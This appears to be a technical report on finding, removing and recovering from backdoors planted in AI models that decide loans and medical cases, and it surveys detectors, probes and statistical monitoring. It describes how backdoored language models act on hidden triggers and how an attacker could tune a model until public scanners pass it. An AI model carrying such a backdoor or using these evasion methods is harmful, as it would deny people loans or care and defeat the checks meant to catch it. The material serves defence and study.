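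None of the white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way. The obfuscation proof requires even the honest model to contain scrambled circuits, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives one reason the proofs are hard to extend. In the 2022 constructions, an honest model's random weights come from a known distribution, so there is a clear standard for what "clean" means. There is no such standard for a trained model, which makes undetectability harder to prove but also leaves a detector without a baseline for comparison.

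Detecting that something is wrong with a model also doesn't guarantee finding the trigger. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier design for language models in which nobody can efficiently activate the backdoor without the key, even with access to all the weights. An auditor might still notice that such a model is unusual.

The theory is therefore most discouraging for a bank that rents a hosted model, because the bank can only send queries and the black-box result applies to any model. A bank that holds the weights has a better chance of finding hidden behaviour, and most practical research on detection assumes access to the weights.

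### What TrojAI found

The largest test of that research was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the training data. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added models for analysing text, detecting malware and controlling simulated agents, and finally large language models.

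Two methods for detecting backdoors emerged. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the tester also has comparable models known to be clean or backdoored. In large models, the backdoor's traces become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from suspicious behaviour to find an input that produces it. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Neither method transferred easily between types of data. A detector built for images often failed on text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work.

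On the official test for one set of language models, four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score about 0.5. But the test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and each produced a fixed response to a fixed phrase. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to 0.5.

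In an earlier round with models that answer questions about a text, however, weakening the backdoors lowered most detectors' ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. The language-model result comes from only a dozen models, but it matters for fraud because an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If the trigger works half the time, about ten of the attacker's twenty accomplices still get their loans from the bank, and the others receive an ordinary refusal.

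The evaluators also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether a backdoor is active. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the response to follow the trigger immediately, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. The evaluators trained these probes on examples that contained the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 without such examples. Both kinds of probe give a warning only when a triggered input arrives, so they can't show that a newly delivered model has no backdoor.

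A detector may also flag a model that nobody has tampered with. TrojAI's researchers found many "natural trojans", where a model has learned a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The bank might reasonably reject such a model, but would be wrong to accuse the supplier of an attack.

Even a reconstructed trigger can be hard to interpret. Some of the programme's researchers turned triggers recovered from an image classifier into more recognisable pictures. As part of a competition, 100 people viewed these pictures and tried to identify each trigger from eight options. While 92% correctly identified a clownfish, only 5% identified the texture of elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

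Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores came from fixed phrases that worked almost every time, so they are weak evidence against this conclusion. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use, and combine this with filters, monitoring, and checks on data and origin. Most hospitals couldn't staff such a team, so a certification body is more realistic for them.

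### Scanning language models

In February 2026, Microsoft described a backdoor scanner for language models that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three signs of a backdoor. First, the model's attention concentrates on a trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so a tester can extract fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Third, part of a trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor.

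The scanner first extracts memorised text, then ranks pieces of it by how much they behave like triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

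Other researchers have confirmed that triggers are imprecise. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger activated the backdoors, and their position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, an attacker can train a model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would remove one of the signs that Microsoft's scanner uses.

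Memorisation is less dependable when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper's own scoring method ranked the text second, between a number and a piece of arithmetic, so an auditor might not have known which of the three was the clue. This tested the scanner's premise on a single model, not the complete scanner.

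The broadest recent comparison is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumed a tester who has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Three methods that searched for the trigger mathematically never found it. Instead, they found other strings that made the model misbehave, of a kind that also works on clean models.

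A much simpler method did better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random words or word fragments, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows that a tester would recognise the trigger after trying it, but doesn't show whether they would think to try it.

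This method could suit a bank quite well, because the bank knows which behaviour to look for. It could take 150 applications that its policy clearly refuses, insert each word into a free-text field and see which words lead to approval. That takes 3.6 million model runs, which is feasible for a small model. Covering every two-word phrase would take 86 billion runs. The bank would also miss a trigger that consists of a particular combination of income, postcode and loan amount.

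Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposes every backdoor. They noticed, however, that some backdoored models became easy to manipulate in general, and that some scored unusually on truthfulness tests. Either sign would justify a closer look, even if the tester never finds the trigger.

### What a clean scan is worth

Microsoft's 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false alarm rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about 11 models in every 1,000, and ten of those would be clean.

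Under the same assumptions, a clean result is more useful, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But this applies only if the attacker plants the kind of backdoor that the scanner was built to find. Microsoft has described its method publicly, and Hughes and colleagues have released their code. An attacker can therefore scan his own model and keep changing it until it passes. A clean result is almost no evidence against a backdoor planted by an attacker who does this.

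Developers of defences often use triggers that look out of place, such as rare words, whereas an attacker can choose words that fit. In tests by Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, the triggers were ordinary medical terms. One attack made a common symptom push a diagnosis towards high blood pressure, and another made mentions of eye problems lead a chatbot to recommend a particular clinic. Defences that look for odd language would probably miss both. SCOUT instead measures how much each word affects the model's answer:

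influence of a word = score for the suspicious answer with the word − score without it.

It averages this over the training examples and removes those that contain the most influential words. Afane and colleagues report that this caught their attacks and took 19% to 32% more time than ordinary fine-tuning. However, the method always removes whatever scores above a chosen percentile, so it would remove some data even from a clean set, and this might include symptoms that really do indicate the disease. It also requires the training data, so a hospital could ask the supplier to use it but usually couldn't run it itself.

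Other methods need evidence that buyers rarely have. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how a model's weights change between saved training stages. It treats poison from the earliest stages as normal and misses backdoors added after the initial training. Sanna's detectors watch an agent's actions instead of its weights, and they did no better than chance on language models absent from their training data. His study excluded altered weights and attackers who try to evade the detector, so its accuracy figures don't apply to either case.

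### Removing a backdoor

A bank that finds a backdoor in a small loan model can have another supplier train a replacement. Replacing a large language model is much more expensive, which is why TrojAI began to study backdoor removal in its second phase. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

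Most studies of backdoor removal check only whether the original trigger still works and whether the model is still accurate. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that these checks can miss new problems, because some methods suppress the response to the original trigger but leave part of the backdoor in place or shift it to a different trigger. The paper's method trains the model to give the same answer with and without an inserted trigger. Huang and colleagues saw a similar shift in some of the models where they had planted a second backdoor to displace the first.

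A model can also detect a trigger in one part and act on it in another. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language, and switching off other features could suppress it. A defender who disables only the features that detect the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

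Methods designed to remove hidden behaviour do better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that trains the model to resist disturbances in its internal activity, which improved removal even without knowledge of the trigger. *DUP* (2025), which identifies poisoned examples and then trains the model to forget them, reports good results even against attacks adapted to it. Its developers designed those attacks themselves, which is a weaker test than attacks by someone with money at stake.

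The bank also can't easily check that the hidden behaviour is gone, because without the trigger it can measure only accuracy on ordinary inputs, which was probably good to begin with. For a model that decides loans or treatments, retraining on data the organisation trusts is usually safer, if it can afford to.

### Shifts that have no trigger

Almost all these tools look for a difference between how a model behaves with and without a trigger, and a diffuse shift produces no such difference. If an attacker lowers the scores of a tenth of applicants by three points, no phrase captures the model's attention or makes its output suddenly uniform. Trigger inversion fails because there is no trigger to reconstruct, and removal methods have no triggered response to suppress. Weight analysis might in principle detect the change, but the detectors in TrojAI were trained to recognise triggered backdoors.

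One group of models in *ToxScreen* showed something close to a diffuse shift. These models wrote negatively about a particular famous person whenever that person came up, without any special word in the prompt. A tester could find this by asking about many famous people and comparing the answers. A lender would have to compare its model's decisions for every group of applicants that an attacker might choose, including groups that its data doesn't record.

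Bias can also get past checks on the training data. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, found that hidden advertisements in an image generator's training images did not cause a mismatch between images and captions, which is a common sign of poisoning. Their tool can detect such samples, but it examines data, so it would not help a buyer who has only the finished weights.

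An ordinary statistical test is more useful here than a backdoor scanner, but it needs a large sample. In the earlier example, the three-point shift lowered the affected group's approval rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the correct rate is 70%, the bank needs about 3,300 applications from that group before the drop reaches three standard deviations. If the bank doesn't know which group to examine, it needs about 33,000 random applications to include that many from the affected group. It then has to check each possible group separately, and each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm.

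If the bank suspects a particular field, such as the postcode, it can avoid most of this work by scoring the same application twice with only that field changed. A three-point difference will show up in the first pair. But a model that has not been tampered with might also score postcodes differently, because repayment rates differ between them. To tell whether an attacker caused the difference, the bank needs to know what score its own policy would have given, based on records or a model that the supplier could not have altered.

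## Checking live decisions and recovering from a compromise

A lender that can't prove its model is uncompromised can still monitor its decisions. In the earlier example, the lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and a three-point shift against a tenth of the applicants denies loans to 240 people who would otherwise get them. Suppose the lender knows that its own policy would approve 60% of applicants, both overall and in the affected group.

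### Which approval rates to watch

Approval rates vary by chance even without an attack. The usual size of this variation, the standard error, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the expected rate and n the number of applications. For all 100,000 applications it is 0.155 percentage points. The attack lowers the overall rate by 0.24 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone produces a drop that large about one year in 16. In the affected group of 10,000, the rate falls by 2.4 points against a standard error of 0.49. That is 4.9 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

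The lender gets only about 833 applications from the group in a single month, so the same drop is about 1.4 standard errors, and checking each month separately would miss the attack. If the lender adds the months together, the drop reaches three standard errors after four and a half months, by which time about 90 people have lost a loan. Detection takes longer if the lender isn't sure of the 60%. If it estimates that rate from one earlier year of the same size, the full year's drop is only 3.5 standard errors.

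The lender also has to examine the right group. If half the people in its segment of 10,000 are unaffected, the drop halves to 1.2 points, or 2.4 standard errors. The lender should group decisions by model version, connector and relay as well as by district and age band, because an attack through one compromised component affects only the decisions that component handled.

Checking many segments causes false alarms. With 200 segments and an alarm at three standard errors in either direction, a yearly check produces a false alarm about every other year, and monthly checks produce six or seven a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a yearly check below 5%, the lender has to raise the threshold to 3.7 standard errors, or to 4.6 if it has 10,000 segments. The attack's shift of 4.9 standard errors still exceeds both thresholds, although random variation would hide it in more than a third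 of years at the higher one. The lender can therefore check many segments and still have a good chance of detecting a shift of this size, but these checks would not detect twenty accomplices spread across the whole country.

### Drift or attack

An approval rate can also fall because of a recession, or because an advertising campaign attracted weaker applicants. To distinguish such drift from a change in the system, the lender can send the same set of old applications through the live system every week. The applications never change, so a lasting change in the results must come from the system.

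Hosted models vary slightly from run to run. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated questions that Jev normally answered correctly and got 4 wrong answers in 2,388 calls, or 0.17%. At that rate, replaying the group's 10,000 applications would change about 17 decisions by chance, compared with 240 changed by the attack.

The replay can't reveal changes the attacker made to the model before the first run. An attacker who recognises the old applications can also make the model answer them as before, so the lender should mix them with new ones and vary details that don't affect the decision. Ordinary updates also change results, so the supplier would have to explain which update caused which change.

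### Borrowers who never get to repay

Ideally, the lender would check its decisions against what borrowers did later. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes an obstacle to this from his work for a microlending company. Repayment records showed whether a new model was right to refuse someone the loan officers had approved, but they couldn't show whether it was right to approve someone the officers had refused, because that person never received a loan. For the same reason, repayment records would not reveal an attack that causes wrong refusals.

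Suppose the lender compares its live system with a clean reference model. In the simplest case D'Amour describes, the range of uncertainty about which system makes costlier mistakes is

(1 + ℓ) × share of applicants whom the live system refuses and the reference would approve,

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to lending to a bad one. If that share is 2% and ℓ is 0.2, the uncertainty equals the cost of 2,400 bad loans in 100,000 applications. More repayment data from the approved borrowers would not narrow it.

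Approving some applicants at random supplies the missing outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,967 such loans from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. The random loans can't be representative of all applicants, although the paper treats them as if they were. Monedo accepted about 69% of its other applicants, so even if every refused applicant's loan had gone bad, the overall rate would have been 58%. The random loans probably came from a different period or a riskier mix of people.

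The study is still good evidence that testing a model on approved loans alone is misleading. When the researchers estimated a model's AUC from those loans, they were typically off by 0.12. Filling in likely outcomes for refused applicants reduced the error to 0.01. They suggest that a lender's current scoring model can supply these outcomes. A lender that suspects an attack should use another source, or the estimate will repeat the attacker's scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing on approved applicants also misrepresented how fair a credit model was.

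Random approvals would not expose a three-point shift. Suppose 10% of the wrongly refused borrowers would default, compared with 12% of those just below the true cutoff. The lender would need about 4,400 loans from each group to tell them apart reliably, but the attack produces only 240 wrong refusals a year. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between loan officers as a cheaper source of outcomes, since one officer may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. But if the same compromised model advises all the officers, their decisions will differ less.

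### Comparison with another model

The lender can learn more from a reference model that scores every application without affecting the decision. Suppose the reference model would normally approve 2% of applicants whom the live model refuses, which is 200 people in the affected group. If it also agrees with the lender's policy on three-quarters of the 240 people the attack harms, the attack adds 180 disagreements between the two models. The table compares the two signals in standard errors.

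| What the lender counts | All applications, one year | Affected group, one year | Affected group, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Refusals that the reference would approve | 4.1 | 12.9 | 3.7 |

The second count works better because both models score the same people, so month-to-month differences in applicants mostly cancel out. Counting disagreements in only one direction also matters because the reference would have refused 60 of the 240 applications anyway. On those, the attack turns a disagreement into an agreement, which would lower a count of both directions.

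An older version of the live model makes a good reference if it predates the attack, although it gradually goes out of date. A model from another supplier is more current but disagrees with the live model more often. A simple scorecard that the lender built in-house will disagree most, but no supplier can alter it.

*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes a medical version of this idea. MEDLEY runs several models on the same patient and shows the doctor the minority answers as well as the most common one, with notes on where each model came from. The demonstration used more than 30 language models and 12 invented cases. Agreement among the models ranged from 48% on a case of dementia with Lewy bodies to 95% on one of sarcoidosis. The demonstration was designed to reveal differences of medical opinion,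 and nobody had tampered with the models.

In their later study of hospital attacks, Abtahi and colleagues suggest using MEDLEY to detect poisoning. A hospital might compare its X-ray model with the two previous versions and with other suppliers' models. For liver transplants, it could compare a model's ranking with a standard formula for the severity of liver disease and with doctors' judgement. Even expert radiologists disagree on 3% to 5% of cases, so the hospital would first measure its normal level of disagreement, then look for a sudden rise for one group of patients or one type of decision.

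The researchers label all these arrangements "unvalidated". They have not measured how much computing the arrangements need, how many alerts they produce or how many of those alerts are false. At a 4% disagreement rate, a hospital with 50,000 scans a year would have 2,000 disputed scans before any attack, so staff would have to track the pattern of disagreements instead of investigating each scan.

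The proposal also has a serious weakness if the models share a base model. Abtahi and colleagues suspect one supplier's model if it differs from the others. They take it as a sign of legitimate change, such as new medical knowledge, if varied models agree with one another but differ from their older versions. But if several suppliers had adapted the same poisoned base model, their new versions would all differ from the old ones in the same way, and the hospital would mistake the attack for legitimate change.

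### When the models are wrong together

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so a lender that picks the two best models may get less independence than it expects.

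In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail separately. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, which reveals shared patterns in the text. They then tested 38 models on ten other sets of questions and scored each pair on shared errors, with 0 meaning no more than chance predicts. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so choosing models this way roughly halved the excess of shared errors. Similarity in meaning was of no use by itself, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

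Shared errors make majority voting a poor defence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so checking for disagreement would have flagged nearly all of the vote's errors. This supports showing minority answers, as MEDLEY does, although a person still has to work out which answer is correct.

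High confidence doesn't rule out shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult questions and found that they gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. All four models got six of the questions wrong. The result is preliminary because the test had so few questions.

These experiments concern ordinary mistakes, not planted ones. If two clean models make the same ordinary mistakes, they disagree less often, so a fault planted in one of them stands out more. The lender mainly needs a reference model that the attacker hasn't compromised. Shared mistakes are still a warning, because they may come from shared training data, which an attacker could have poisoned for both models.

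Shared errors can also reveal a relationship that suppliers haven't disclosed. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between them. A lender could run the same test before accepting a second model as independent, and should keep its own scorecard as a further reference in case the test misses a connection.

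### People who decide without seeing the score

People's decisions can also serve as a reference for checking the model's, provided they don't see the model's answer first. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases with or without a risk score. Seeing the score lowered the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. A score can therefore bring out reviewers' own biases as well as lead them to repeat the model's errors, as many clinicians did when given wrong advice.

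In blind re-decision, a lender picks random cases and gives a loan officer the original documents without the score, the model's reasons or the outcome. The sample should include both approvals and refusals, so that a case's selection doesn't hint at its outcome. Software outside the supplier's control should pick the cases after the model has answered, or an attacker could make the model behave well on those cases alone. D'Amour points out that a lender can rerun a model on old cases but can't do the same with a loan officer. The lender therefore has to collect blind decisions all the time rather than wait until after an attack.

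A purely random sample of 1,000 cases would include only two or three of the 240 wrong refusals, while two honest officers might disagree on a hundred cases. Sampling mainly from refusals just below the cutoff works better. If officers would approve 40% of such applicants in general but 60% of those in the affected group, comparing 100 files from each would show a difference of about three standard errors. Reviewing the 200 files at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours.

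Blind review can also find the twenty accomplices, though it takes far more work. They are among 60,000 approvals, so a random sample of 9,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading those files takes 3,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. That much work is reasonable if the loans total £1 million, because one absurd approval may be enough to start an investigation.

### What one component may decide alone

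The lender can also limit the damage in advance. If the model can't approve more than £10,000 without separate evidence of income, twenty accomplices can take £200,000 instead of £1 million. The limit belongs in a fixed check outside the model, as in ConfGuard. In a hospital, a model might be allowed to flag a suspicious finding for a radiologist but not to clear a scan by itself. This approach works less well when a model orders patients in a waiting room, because moving one patient up moves others down.

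Many services instead rely on the model's own confidence, acting on an answer if the confidence is high enough and sending the rest to a person. Hu and colleagues tested this with a threshold of 0.8, using Jev and text that an outsider might write, such as a note attached to an insurance claim. They altered the text without changing the correct answer. Before the attacks, 99.4% of the correct, confident answers in the test stayed above the threshold, and none was wrong. Under attack, only 58.7% of answers stayed above it, so people would have had to handle the rest. Of the answers the service would still have acted on, 23.5% were wrong.

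Of the attacked requests, 13.8% ended in a wrong action. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the share of carried-out answers that were wrong to 7.9%, but the service could then automate only 37.7% of requests. Another model, Decider-4B, kept 78.5% of its answers above 0.8, and a third of attacked requests ended in a wrong action. Kev-4B took the wrong action on only 2.5% of requests but sent almost half of them to people.

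Hu and colleagues list extra review work as a possible goal for an attacker, but their attacks searched for wrong answers, so the overload was a side effect. An attacker who aimed for low confidence could probably cause more of it. The study excluded compromised suppliers, who could report low confidence whenever they liked. If the lender receives 100,000 applications a year and its staff normally review 5,000, a component that marked 41.3% of all applications as uncertain would give them 41,300 to review. Hurried reviewers might then approve the one case the attacker cares about without checking it properly.

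The lender should therefore investigate the component when the number of cases sent for review suddenly rises. Meanwhile, it can sort the review queue by possible harm instead of the model's confidence, and use its fixed rules to decide the clear cases. The officers who do blind re-decisions should stay on that work, because moving them to the queue would stop the check most likely to reveal a compromise.

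### Updates in stages

An update gives the attacker a new opportunity, but it also lets the lender compare two versions. The lender can first run the new version alongside the old one, without using its decisions, and review the applications on which they differ. It can then let the new version decide for a small random share of applicants. If that share is 5%, an update that would wrongly refuse 20 people a month in full use would refuse about one.

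Random assignment also avoids the problem of missing repayment data. Suppose each version decides 10,000 applications, and the new one lowers every applicant's score by three points.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6,000 | 5,760 |
| Approved and later defaulted | 300 | 280 |
| Approved and repaid | 5,700 | 5,480 |

Applicants were assigned at random, so both groups contain about the same number of good borrowers. The new version must have refused about 220 more of them, although the lender can't say which ones. The difference is about three standard errors. D'Amour explains the general form of this argument, which comes from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The argument assumes that the decision about one applicant doesn't affect the decision about another, so it fails for a housing list with a fixed number of flats. The lender also has to wait for the loans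 to mature.

A backdoor can pass through every stage if no applicant uses the trigger. Slow updates also delay security fixes, so the lender needs a faster route for urgent ones.

### Records that make a rerun possible

If a check reveals a compromise, the lender has to work out what it should have decided. For each case it needs the original documents, the facts extracted from them, any passages or tool results the model received, the exact question, and the model's answer. It also needs the version of every component, the rules and cutoff in force, and any change a person made.

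The supplier must not be able to edit these records, and the lender has to keep them for longer than an attack might stay hidden. That conflicts with privacy rules against keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the lender should set and justify a retention period in advance. The lender also needs to keep old model files or, if the model is hosted, secure access to old versions by contract.

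### Rerunning past cases

The lender should stop using the compromised component but keep a copy as evidence. It then has to find out when the compromise began. If it has twelve monthly versions and a test that reveals the fault, it can test one from the middle of the year and rule out the half that can't contain the change. Repeating this finds the first bad version in about four tests, provided the fault stayed in every version after it appeared.

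An untampered earlier version of the same model is the best one for the rerun. If nothing else has changed, it identifies the 240 wrong refusals and no others. With the independent reference model from the earlier example, the rerun lists 2,180 refusals to reconsider, of which the attack caused only 180. It misses the other 60 victims because the reference model would refuse them too. Reading all the listed files takes about 730 hours. If the lender knows which group the attacker chose, the list shrinks to 380 files, which take 127 hours to read.

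A clean model doesn't help if the attacker falsified its inputs. The lender then has to extract the facts again from the original documents or ask the outside source for correct ones. If an agency ranks people for scarce places, it has to rerun the whole list, because some victims have correct files but lost their places to someone else. Any organisation should also mark the affected decisions in its records. Otherwise, it may train the replacement model on them and bring back the fault.

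### Telling people and reversing decisions

The supplier and its other customers, who may be using the same component, need to know immediately. Regulators may also require a report. The GDPR defines unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach. That definition plausibly covers a falsified credit history, but it less clearly covers a wrong score produced by altered model weights.

The lender should write to everyone whose decision changes after the rerun. The rerun will miss some victims, so the lender should also publish the dates of the compromise and let anyone it refused in that period ask for a new decision. Otherwise, the 60 people the reference model missed would never learn that they had grounds to complain.

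How much the organisation can put right depends on the decision.

| Wrong decision | What it can still do | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | Offer the loan on the original terms and pay compensation | A house that someone else has bought |
| Undeserved loan | Recover the money if the borrower took part in the fraud | Money the borrower has spent or hidden |
| Refused benefit | Pay the arrears | Months without money for food or rent |
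| Missed cancer | Recall the patient and read the scan again | The months the tumour had to grow |
| Flat given to the wrong family | Offer the next suitable flat | The years that the displaced family spent waiting |

These differences should also determine how much an organization checks beforehand. A lender can reasonably correct some refusals afterwards, but a hospital should spend more on catching a cancer the system missed before the patient goes home.

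### Working without the component

An organisation can switch off the component more easily if it knows how long it can manage without it. The lender receives 400 applications per working day. A loan officer who spends 20 minutes on each can decide 24 a day, so replacing the model completely takes about 17 officers. If only five are available, they decide 120 applications a day, and the backlog grows by 280 a day. After just over four days, new applicants face a wait of ten working days.

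If the lender's own rules can safely settle 70% of applications, the five officers can handle the remaining 120 a day indefinitely. The lender should test this by switching the model off for a day before an emergency forces it to. Officers who regularly decide cases without seeing the model's output will also be better prepared to work when it is unavailable.
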